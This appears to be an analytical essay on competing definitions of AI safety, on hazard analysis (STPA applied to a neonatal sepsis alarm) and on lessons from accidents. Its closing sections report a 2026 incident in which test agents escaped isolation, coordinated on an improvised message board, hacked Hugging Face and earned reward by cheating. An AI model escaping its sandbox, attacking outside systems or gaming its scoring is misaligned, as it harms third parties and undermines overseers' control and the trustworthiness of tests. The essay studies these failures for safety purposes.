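Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mostly on quotations. They cite an influential research agenda that emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", and a study of the AI safety community which found that practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. They also cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation in the field, which says that researchers should prioritise aligning future systems with human interests. But definitions and mission statements record what people profess, so by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own distinction they are weak evidence about the operative concept. Rejected grant applications and counts of who cites whom would be better evidence. The quotations do show that researchers disagree even about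 the concept they profess.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They say the concept should explain what unites the research that everybody already regards as AI safety, and that adopting it should help reduce harm from AI.

On explanation, they compare their proposal with a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. Much of the field's central technical work does not fit that limit. Researchers who study why a model fails on unusual inputs, or how to train it on human preferences, mostly experiment on existing models, and their results apply to small harms as well as large ones. Small and large harms can also share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text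 contained such material.

A common cause gives two groups good reason to read each other's papers, but weaker reason to form one field. Bacteria cause both food poisoning and tooth decay, for example, yet food hygiene and dentistry are separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini need to show that the two groups belong in one field because they oppose any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name.

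Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two communities to compare how much harm each would prevent. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects by how much harm they expect each one to prevent, and governments choose experts on the same basis. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second community to prevent less harm, because it rejects some good projects and useful experts without considering how much harm they could prevent.

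They also point to a kind of gatekeeping. If safety means avoiding future catastrophe, a researcher who experiments on a current model has to add a claim that the results will carry over to later ones. In practice, only researchers who already accept the catastrophic view add it, so two teams could run similar experiments and only one would count as doing AI safety. A developer could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of the products it sells now.

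The comparison between scenarios is of limited use because it depends on estimates that are hard to make. The Safe Scenario ranks projects by expected harm prevented, so no restricted ranking can beat it if people estimate that harm well. But nobody can reliably estimate how much a given project reduces the chance of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A funder who wants proof of merit would therefore tend to choose that work, even when a project on catastrophic risk was worth more.

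They consider the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it had more merit, though they suspect it does not. This reply would be adequate if funders could judge merit perfectly. If their estimates are poor, reserving part of the budget for catastrophic risks could be better or worse than ranking everything together, depending on which way the estimates err.

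Someone could also accept the Safety Conception and still devote almost all resources to preventing extinction. In Krueger's hypothetical case, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone who believes the real probability is far higher will rank extinction above most other harms. The definition determines which problems are eligible for attention or money, but not how much each should get.

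The Safety Conception covers a wide range of harms, but it leaves out some topics that critics of the technology industry might want to discuss. Questions about power and legitimacy often don't concern harm. For example, a government might use AI to make accurate and beneficial decisions that nobody authorised it to make. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave such questions mostly to other fields, and cite Lazar's own work on power as an example. They also exclude research into transparency as an end in itself, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and uses of AI to improve human life.

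They argue from the definition that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should not require applicants to mention existential risk. They also advise researchers who study toxic language to follow work on the internal mechanisms of models, and those who study deception by AI to draw on research about misinformation.

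### The case for a narrow field

A field can be narrow because it studies only one kind of cause or only one level of severity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is narrow by cause. It covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. One of its research problems is how to avoid side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase because its objective includes nothing about vases. Another is "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

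*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses strong support for "work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" in its introduction, then turns to accidents as another class of problem. It also avoids stories about superintelligent machines. Its scope therefore includes a robot that breaks a vase but excludes a deliberate attack that kills thousands. This narrow scope produced a list of problems "ready for experimentation today", which a machine learning researcher could start on without first settling any political question.

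At the time, the researchers who felt excluded were often those worried about the long term. In *Transcript*, an interview with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled watching that summer's White House symposia on AI, where speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues. An agenda about ordinary accidents gave the two sides something they could both work on.

The boundary is less clear than the list of excluded topics makes it look. The healthcare algorithm that predicted costs meets the paper's definition of an accident because it had the wrong objective and produced a harmful result that its developers did not expect, but most people would call it a fairness problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the paper's definition as close to their own, but they overlook the word "unintended", which rules out misuse.

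Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tested the scheme by matching three of its problems to real cases and looking for what it left out of each. The original scheme sorts problems by where the technical design process went wrong, and its standard for judging a system is what a human designer had in mind. That standard works when a designer wanted a clean floor and an unbroken vase, but it is little help when an employer and the employees disagree about what a scheduling system is for. By that standard, a system that does exactly what the employer wanted has not had an accident, even if the employees object to it.

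People who worry about extinction usually decide what counts as AI safety by how severe the harm would be, and some of them regret the term's broader use. David Krueger's blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* gives a first-hand account of the terms' history. He thinks researchers concerned with existential risk adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their subject respectable, by including problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly succeeded. When Krueger joined the UK's AI Safety Institute as a research director, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger writes that the longer phrase had become popular as a way to fight "exactly this dilution" of the shorter one.

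Some writers chose a blunter name. A post on MIRI's website (2023) calls its subject an "AI notkilleveryoneism" problem, with "alignment" in brackets as a gloss. The name is partly a joke, but it is too specific to cover biased hiring software. It also fits poorly with some outcomes that worry the same community, such as one where people stay alive and wealthy but lose control of their institutions.

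There are substantive reasons to want a separate field as well as a separate word. A society can learn from a biased benefits system by investigating, compensating people and replacing the software, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Researchers therefore have to reason about systems that don't exist yet, using theory, forecasts and experiments on weaker models. Reviewers who are used to documented harm may judge such work speculative, and it might do poorly if it had to compete under their standards. A separate field lets people develop standards suited to the problem, but those standards may become too lenient because everybody who applies them already accepts the field's premise.

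Krueger also describes a political drawback of the wide label. Developers made racial and gender bias an early target of their safety work on language models. He believes the Trump administration and technology interests then used this association to dismiss AI safety, along with concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, as "wokeness". He links this to the partial rebranding of the field as "AI security". If he is right, widening a concept can reduce its practical value, a possibility Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not weigh. But this is one participant's account. Krueger is unsure how well the tactic has worked and thinks the confusion over the word has not done much damage overall.

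Others object to a wide label without being especially concerned about extinction. In a response quoted by Fearnley and Habli, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the UK's 2023 summit stretched "safety" to cover human rights, the United Nations' development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers as well as prevent injuries. These critics worry that a word covering every drawback of software is too broad to guide what anyone does.

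### Replies to the dilution objection

People who complain about dilution assume that the word once had a purer meaning. Fearnley and Habli, safety engineering researchers at the University of York, examine that assumption using "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of cases, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child, but it now also covers adults at work and single incidents.

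They start from the engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. By that definition, they class concern about systemic injustice as horizontal creep and concern about everyday emotional wellbeing as vertical creep. They also class existential risk as horizontal creep, which would mean that the people who accuse others of diluting "AI safety" have stretched "safety" themselves.

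This is only partly convincing. Death is the most traditional safety concern, so extinction seems to be a larger harm of a familiar kind. Fearnley and Habli make a stronger case when they point out that existential risk now includes the loss of human agency and autonomy, which engineers did not traditionally count. Their baseline is also open to dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", so someone who starts from the phrase will see only bias as new, while someone who starts from engineering will see both bias and extinction as new.

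Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good overall. They describe one benefit for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" meant avoiding injury, everyone knew what such an argument had to prove. Now a developer has to say which harms it covers, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also warn that people who confuse safety with other good properties may present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Misleading claims about safety, known as "safetywashing", are therefore a risk under either definition. A company can ignore present harms under a definition limited to catastrophes, or choose whichever improvement is easiest to report under a wide one.

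Some people who study present harms reject the label "AI safety" altogether. In November 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Brian Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, objected that even this wide definition tied policymaking to "safe AI". The worry is that a government which asks how to make a system safe has already partly decided to use it. But a safety assessment can end in refusal, as when engineers sometimes conclude that nobody can operate a plant safely. Whether this happens in practice depends on who commissions the assessment.

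### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a second restriction, which they call the "Engineering Conception", that work counts as AI safety only if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They do not object to the weaker claim, made by many writers, that AI researchers should borrow from safety engineering. They think Weidinger and colleagues' paper on evaluation suggests the stronger view, but researchers can borrow an approach from engineering without excluding other work from AI safety.

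The strong view would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and debates about whose values an AI should follow. It would also exclude proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous, agentic AI.

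Kroll and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think writers on AI safety often wrongly assume that AI is so alien that people have to reinvent safety from scratch. They sort most existing research into work that makes components more reliable, work that makes components perform better (in which they include alignment), and auditing or documentation rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. They advise companies to appoint senior people responsible for safety, trace who set each requirement, and tolerate "curmudgeons", employees who habitually expect things to go wrong. They do not consider hypothetical future systems.

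Part of this dispute comes from different ideas of engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the restriction as making AI safety a largely technical discipline. Kroll and colleagues think engineers who leave out incentives and office culture are doing the job badly. Because they treat governance as part of the system, a licensing scheme would fit within their version of engineering, though philosophical arguments about power-seeking would still fit badly.

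The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Safety engineers have learned much of what they know from disasters, and Kroll and colleagues repeat the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Learning from disasters gives these lessons a solid basis, but it does not help with a danger that has no precedent. Yet Kroll and colleagues' method does not strictly need a precedent, since an analyst could list "humans lose the ability to shut the system down" as an unacceptable loss. Their refusal to consider future systems therefore reflects their judgement about which risks deserve attention more than any limit of the method.

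System safety has traditionally examined many kinds of causes but counted only a few kinds of harm. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) ask whether it should count more. They explain that engineers concentrated on physical damage to people, property and, more recently, the environment because almost everyone agrees that such damage is bad, it is fairly easy to observe, and older machines could cause few other kinds of harm. When engineers studied mental overload in pilots, it was usually because an overloaded pilot might crash.

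They want AI safety to include psychological harm in its own right. Their precedent is social media, where evidence of distress and disordered eating led lawmakers to change the rules. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for instance, defines harm as "physical or psychological". For AI, they cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 percent of prompts containing phrases such as "thinspiration". The tests measured the chatbots' output and do not show how many users it hurt. Another example is Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy consultations, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out sooner, a hazard that examining Dora's answers would not reveal.

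Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues set a low threshold for psychological harm, which includes any emotional or mental suffering or distress, even frustration. This threshold is workable because they count a system as unsafe only if its risk of harm is unacceptable, and some risk of annoying people is plainly acceptable. They illustrate the method with a "bow-tie" diagram, which has an undesired event in the middle, such as abusive output from a chatbot. The left side shows the event's causes and the measures that might prevent it, and the right side shows its consequences and the measures that might soften them, such as a limit on how long someone can keep chatting.

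Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues would not include systemic harms, such as discrimination or damage to democracy, in AI safety. These harms develop slowly, depend on politics and culture, and do not show up directly in a model's outputs, so engineers have no good way of estimating them. Including them would also require engineers to guard against nearly every undesirable outcome. They therefore separate safe AI, which limits physical and psychological harm, from ethical AI, which must meet that standard and also deal with social, political, economic and other harms.

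The practical part of this argument is stronger, because a safety engineer who signs off a system's effect on democracy is claiming knowledge that no engineer has. But it depends on the limits of present methods and would lose its force if those methods improved. The tradition is also a little less strict than *Risk of What?* suggests. A later paper by Fearnley and Habli, which has two authors in common with *Risk of What?*, includes trauma and other severe psychological injury in the traditional baseline.

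The healthcare algorithm falls on both sides of their line between safety and ethics. It belongs to safety because a patient who misses treatment and becomes sicker has suffered physical harm, and to ethics because the racial pattern is a systemic harm. But researchers discovered that the algorithm was missing sick people by way of the racial pattern. A safety team that left race to its colleagues in ethics might have found that the algorithm predicted cost well and stopped there.

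### Incomplete goals and excluded people

A mathematical result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives some support to the idea that safety and fairness share problems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a principal, the person for whom an AI acts, in a world with limited resources. The principal values several features of that world, but the AI's goal measures only some of them. Once all the resources are in use, the AI can improve a measured feature only by taking resources from elsewhere. Taking them from an unmeasured feature does not lower its measured performance, so it keeps taking them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive the necessary and sufficient conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete goal indefinitely makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low.

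Dylan Hadfield-Menell later applied the same reasoning to people. In the abstract of his talk "You Can't Have AI Safety Without Inclusion", printed in Stanford HAI's *November 17 Agenda* for a 2023 workshop, he replaced the features that one person values with the values of different people. An AI that optimises for only some people's values can then be expected to harm the people it leaves out. He concluded that aligning an AI with the values of a single person or organisation is dangerous.

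A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that an AI divides 10 units of some resource between two groups, giving *a* units to group A and *b* units to group B, and that total welfare is:

$$W = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b = 10$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit benefits a group less than the one before. Suppose the AI's goal mentions only group A, and the AI starts by giving A one unit, then moves resources towards A step by step.

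| Units for A | Units for B | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.00 | 3.16 |

Total welfare rises at first because A starts with very little. It peaks at the equal split and then falls, while the AI's measure of success keeps improving. In the last step, A gains 0.16 and B loses 1.00. Anyone who tested the system only during the early steps would have concluded that its goal was good.

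In this example, the total never drops below 3.16. For welfare to become "arbitrarily low", as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, losing the last of something must be disastrous. This happens if welfare is ln *a* + ln *b*. The equal split then gives 3.22, leaving B with 0.01 units gives −2.30, and the total falls without limit as B's share approaches zero. If each unit were always worth the same, however, the total would be 10 for every division. Group B would still end up with nothing, but anyone objecting to that outcome would have to appeal to fairness rather than total welfare.

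Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two changes that can lead to better results. The goal can refer to the full state of the world, here including *b*, or the principal can update the goal over time, which would allow somebody to notice B's losses near the equal split and intervene. The second change requires someone to watch group B and have the authority to change the system, so it depends on the organisation as well as the mathematics.

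One objection is that real people's interests are not independent. Employers need healthy workers, neighbours breathe the same air, and many people care about strangers, so an AI that served group A well would also give something to group B. If A's welfare in the example also rises by half of B's, the AI maximises √*a* + ½√*b* and gives B two units, which brings the combined total back up to 4.24. But the link has to be fairly strong. If A's welfare rises by only a tenth of B's, B gets about 0.1 units and the total is 3.46. Interests can also conflict, as when A benefits from B's weakness, and then B would do even worse.

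The argument is most worrying when one group has little need for another. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to create more such cases, because a government or company that can replace workers, soldiers and taxpayers has less reason to look after them. The model overstates the danger where people still depend on one another.

The result concerns what belongs in an AI's goal and does not by itself show who belongs in AI safety. A research team drawn entirely from group A could include *b* if it knew enough about group B, and a mixed team could still leave it out. In the healthcare case, developers who worried about bias missed the error, and outside researchers later found it.

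## Hazard analyses and accident studies

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants use hazard analysis to look for hidden faults before an accident, and they study accidents to learn about the faults they missed. The healthcare algorithm's cost target is an example of a hidden fault. For both methods, engineers must decide which people and organisations to examine, so their work shows how analysts draw a system boundary in practice.

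### A hazard analysis of a sepsis alarm

Early methods of hazard analysis, some dating from the 1940s, traced accidents through a chain of broken parts and human errors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with a colleague, focuses instead on failures of control. The analyst identifies who or what should keep the system within safe limits and asks how that control could fail, even if every part works.

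*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The alarm uses linear regression, a simple statistical method. Researchers at a Dutch hospital were developing it to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that begins after the first week of life. The early symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests are of limited use until the disease is fairly advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, despite the side effects in infants.

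An STPA analyst begins by listing losses, meaning anything of value that the people involved could lose. For the sepsis alarm, these were a baby's life or health, staff time, the reputation of doctors and the hospital, patient privacy, and the quality of care and technology. The analyst then draws a boundary around what designers can influence and lists the hazards inside it that could lead to those losses.

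Rismani and colleagues drew separate boundaries around collecting the data, building the model and using it on the ward. One hazard in the data was that the training records might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could do well on such records by detecting the doctor's suspicion, and would then give no useful early warning.

The next step is to diagram the control structure, with downward arrows for control actions, such as ordering a test, and upward arrows for feedback, such as the result. Rismani and colleagues had to draw the ward's diagram twice because the alarm's place in it depends on hospital policy, even when the model is the same. The alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm sits above them in the diagram and controls what they do.

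The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. The table applies STPA's four standard possibilities to two actions from the sepsis case.

| How the action could be unsafe | A doctor orders a blood test | The system raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | A baby with sepsis goes untested | The risk is high but there is no alarm |
| It happens when it should not | A healthy baby has an unnecessary test | There is a false alarm |
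| The timing is wrong | The test comes too late, or too early to be useful | The alarm comes too late |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | Not applicable to a single order | Alarms are so frequent that doctors stop responding |

Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why somebody might take an unsafe action. A doctor might delay a test because they took the alarm's silence as a sign that the baby was well. The data team might choose the wrong records because they never asked doctors which ones mattered. Rismani and colleagues found 33 unsafe control actions in the sepsis case: nine in collecting the data, twelve in building the model and twelve on the ward.

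### What a test of the model would miss

An audit of the sepsis model alone could find acceptable accuracy and fairness. Rismani and colleagues point out that a baby could still die because a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much. Finding this hazard requires examining the model and the doctor together.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap could be. Suppose the hospital runs the model 1,000 times, and sepsis is developing in 20 of those cases. If the model raises an alarm in 90 percent of the cases with sepsis and 10 percent of those without, it produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If doctors get tired of false alarms and ignore half of all alarms, they will act on only 9 of the 20 real cases, even though the model would still catch 90 percent in a test.

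STPA can also help a hospital work out who should fix a problem. A misdiagnosis might result from a gap in the training data, a badly trained model or a doctor who did not understand the alert, and each appears at a different place in the diagram. Several of these causes can combine in one accident, and a search for a single cause would miss the combination.

The evidence for these advantages is fairly thin. The hospital was running the alarm only in the background for research, so the hazards on the ward are predictions about a system that no doctor was using. Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published work and with experts, but they did not compare their list with one from a second team that audited the model alone. They also attached no probabilities to the 33 unsafe actions, so a hospital that could address only five of them would need another way to choose.

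STPA does not automatically find social problems either. Rismani and colleagues analysed the insulin pump in operation, within a boundary that included the patient and three automated devices but no doctor or carer. They found 17 unsafe control actions, all of which led to too much or too little insulin, and none concerned social or ethical risks. A wider analysis of patient care found that carers might misinterpret the pump's alerts and that doctors might prescribe the pump to unsuitable patients.

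The boundaries in the sepsis case also left people out. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the ward diagram to keep it simple, although they thought both would probably be involved. They listed patient privacy as a possible loss but omitted the staff responsible for protecting it from the data diagram. An analyst could easily correct this. The written diagram helps because a nurse or privacy officer can see that they are missing from it, but STPA does not guarantee that anyone will show it to them.

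### Where STPA works less well

Rismani presented this work at a Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety in November 2023, where participants discussed its limits. According to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), STPA assumes that analysts already know which losses they care about and that people have some control over the system. It could therefore obscure losses that nobody thought to list. It may also work poorly for chatbots, because people can type almost anything into them and get almost anything back.

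Rismani and colleagues had a similar problem with the image generators. They found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to identify who could control a given hazard. They instead drew it around making and publishing one product, such as a storyboard for a video, where the artist chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish. This made the analysis manageable but limited it to one of the tool's many uses. A company releasing a general-purpose chatbot would have to choose a few uses to analyse and accept that it might miss a dangerous one.

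Participants at Stanford also asked about people who cause harm on purpose. Rismani replied that security methods usually suit such cases better, though STPA can treat some of them as control failures. Unlike a distracted doctor, an attacker looks for the weakest point in the hospital's procedures. Dealing with most of the ways an accident could happen therefore makes the system safer against accidents, but an attacker needs only one remaining gap.

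*From Silos to Systems* does not include AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Rismani and colleagues suggest that STPA could still show where people lack control over such agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes the method for the most capable models. It argues that without a systematic method, developers cannot be very confident that they have found every significant risk.

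This is a good argument for having a procedure, but following one does not provide that confidence either. STPA's steps are systematic, but analysts fill them in by brainstorming, and Rismani and colleagues say their own list of loss scenarios is not exhaustive. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists. Little overlap between the lists would suggest that each analyst had missed a lot.

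### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues start from published studies of disasters in spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and finance, because an accident at least shows that a hazard was real. They group the organisational causes those studies identified, then look for the same causes in the AI industry. They call the results "unlearned lessons" because, in their view, somebody usually knew about the hazard beforehand and the organisation did not act.

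The six lessons are that organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush, discourage people from reporting bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

The space shuttle Challenger is the main example of underestimated risk. At hearings in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman showed that a rubber seal failed in the cold. An investigator interested only in components could have stopped there and recommended a better seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead asked why NASA had launched when some engineers knew about the problem. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded part as normal because it has not yet caused a visible disaster.

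A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that people must be able to affect a decision as well as object to it. They see a parallel in AI companies whose safety reviewers cannot veto a release.

The Boeing 737 MAX-8 has been used to illustrate how incentives affect safety. Boeing relied on a subsystem's record in a military tanker and suppressed many safety activities under business pressure. After the crashes, airlines had to ground the whole fleet for well over a year. An AI company faces similar pressure when its internal targets reward releases and growth. The 737 MAX crashes and the NASA disaster suggest different remedies. NASA's decision-makers had heard warnings, so engineers needed more power over the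 launch. The 737 MAX pilots needed information, because they did not know about important features of their own aircraft.

The pattern also occurs without complicated machinery, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows. The bank's risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. They then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. Kroll and colleagues cite it as an example of a culture that rejected bad news. If similar failures occur in banks, reactors and spacecraft, it is reasonable to expect them in AI companies too.

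But the lessons are so general that examples are easy to find. Nearly every large company has deadlines and growth targets, so finding them at an AI developer is weak evidence that an accident is likely there. The lessons also overlap. Chernobyl is an example of three of the six, and the method doesn't show which of the three causes mattered most.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the automation failed, with negligent homicide.

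Kroll and colleagues describe the driver of the Uber car as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human operator who can absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. By 1983, researchers had described how people who watch a machine without actively controlling it become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Footage from inside the car showed that the driver was not always able to act as a backup.

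One cause of the crash was technical, since better recognition software might have prevented it. Another was the design of the driver's job, because Uber relied on a person to do something that people do badly. In STPA terms, the driver was a controller, and the unsafe control action was failing to brake in time. One loss scenario is that a car which does not recognise someone in the road may also give the driver no warning, just when the driver most needs to act.

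The driver may still be partly to blame. A more attentive person might have stopped the car, and a court can consider that. But replacing or punishing one driver would leave the next with the same job, so an investigator who wants to prevent another crash has to ask why Uber chose this safeguard. Kroll and colleagues discuss the crash only briefly and do not describe what Uber's managers knew or how they chose the safeguard. Their account is good evidence that human backups are unreliable, but it contains little about the company's culture.

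### The Hugging Face breach

Far more detail has been published about an accident from July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before anyone knew whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, on 20 July.

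OpenAI then let outside investigators examine what the agents had done. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

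The models' training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the breach. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also blames the models' persistence over long tasks. METR found that agents joined the attack even when they had noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

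In the test, many of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited in the required way. The benchmark's developers had not intended this. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

The agents also misjudged the scoring. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the correct answer to any task, but METR reports that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. In STPA terms, they had an incorrect process model, like the doctor who misreads an alarm. Telling them how the scoring worked might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would then have collected false test results without noticing.

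Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report in August still describes agents trying to find solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The motive affects the remedy. A company that believes its agents were stealing answers will hide the answers better, but if METR is right, the impossible tasks and the agents' beliefs about scoring matter more.

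OpenAI later measured the effect of the setting and reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is the company's own figure, and the word "can" suggests that the drop is not always so large. If the figure is roughly right, a test of the model in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The result concerns software and instructions, so it does not show how much difference better management would have made.

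Staff had several chances to intervene. By 26 May, agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board.

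OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. One team had seen something in May that could have informed a decision in July, but this information did not reach the people who needed it. This resembles what Kroll and colleagues call fragmented knowledge of risk. It differs from the Challenger case because the published accounts do not describe anyone who argued for stopping the tests and was overruled.

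Some causes lay outside OpenAI. The agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing, as Axios reported, and used login credentials already exposed on the internet. An analyst who looked only at OpenAI would miss these causes, including some that Hugging Face could fix without waiting for safer models.

The published evidence about the organisation is much weaker than the evidence about the agents. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response process or its planned fixes. OpenAI says its own report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its procedures separately. Readers therefore know a lot about how agents persuaded one another to join the attack, but not whether a release deadline influenced the decision on 27 June. The fact that most of the data are about the models does not show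 that the main cause was in them.

The investigation was also less independent than an official inquiry would be. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. METR accepted no payment for the work beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

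The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations into root causes, which could take weeks or months. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. Someone using Kroll and colleagues' lessons would also ask who had the authority to stop a test and what they stood to lose by stopping it. The answers may instead come from state officials. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

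### What accident cases can establish

A detailed case can show that a mechanism is real. The breach shows that hundreds of test agents can cooperate to attack an outside company, a possibility someone could have dismissed before July 2026. The transcripts show many of the steps.

Predicting how often such an event will occur is much harder. OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. This is evidence that the breach was not an outlier, although the companies may have found these incidents because they were looking harder. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many similar tests ended without an incident.

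The number of agents does not provide that rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But the agents on the board recruited and instructed one another, so the 700 attackers did not make 700 independent decisions. There might have been almost no attackers if no agent had started the board, and more if the tests had run longer.

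Choosing cases after the fact also makes warning signs look more informative than they are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI projects, 10 ended in serious accidents, and managers ignored warnings in all 10. If managers also ignored warnings in 20 of the other projects, then a third of the projects with ignored warnings had an accident (10 out of 30). If they ignored warnings in 500 of the others, only about 2 percent did (10 out of 510). Someone who studied only the ten accidents would find ignored warnings in every one in both situations, and might draw the same lesson.

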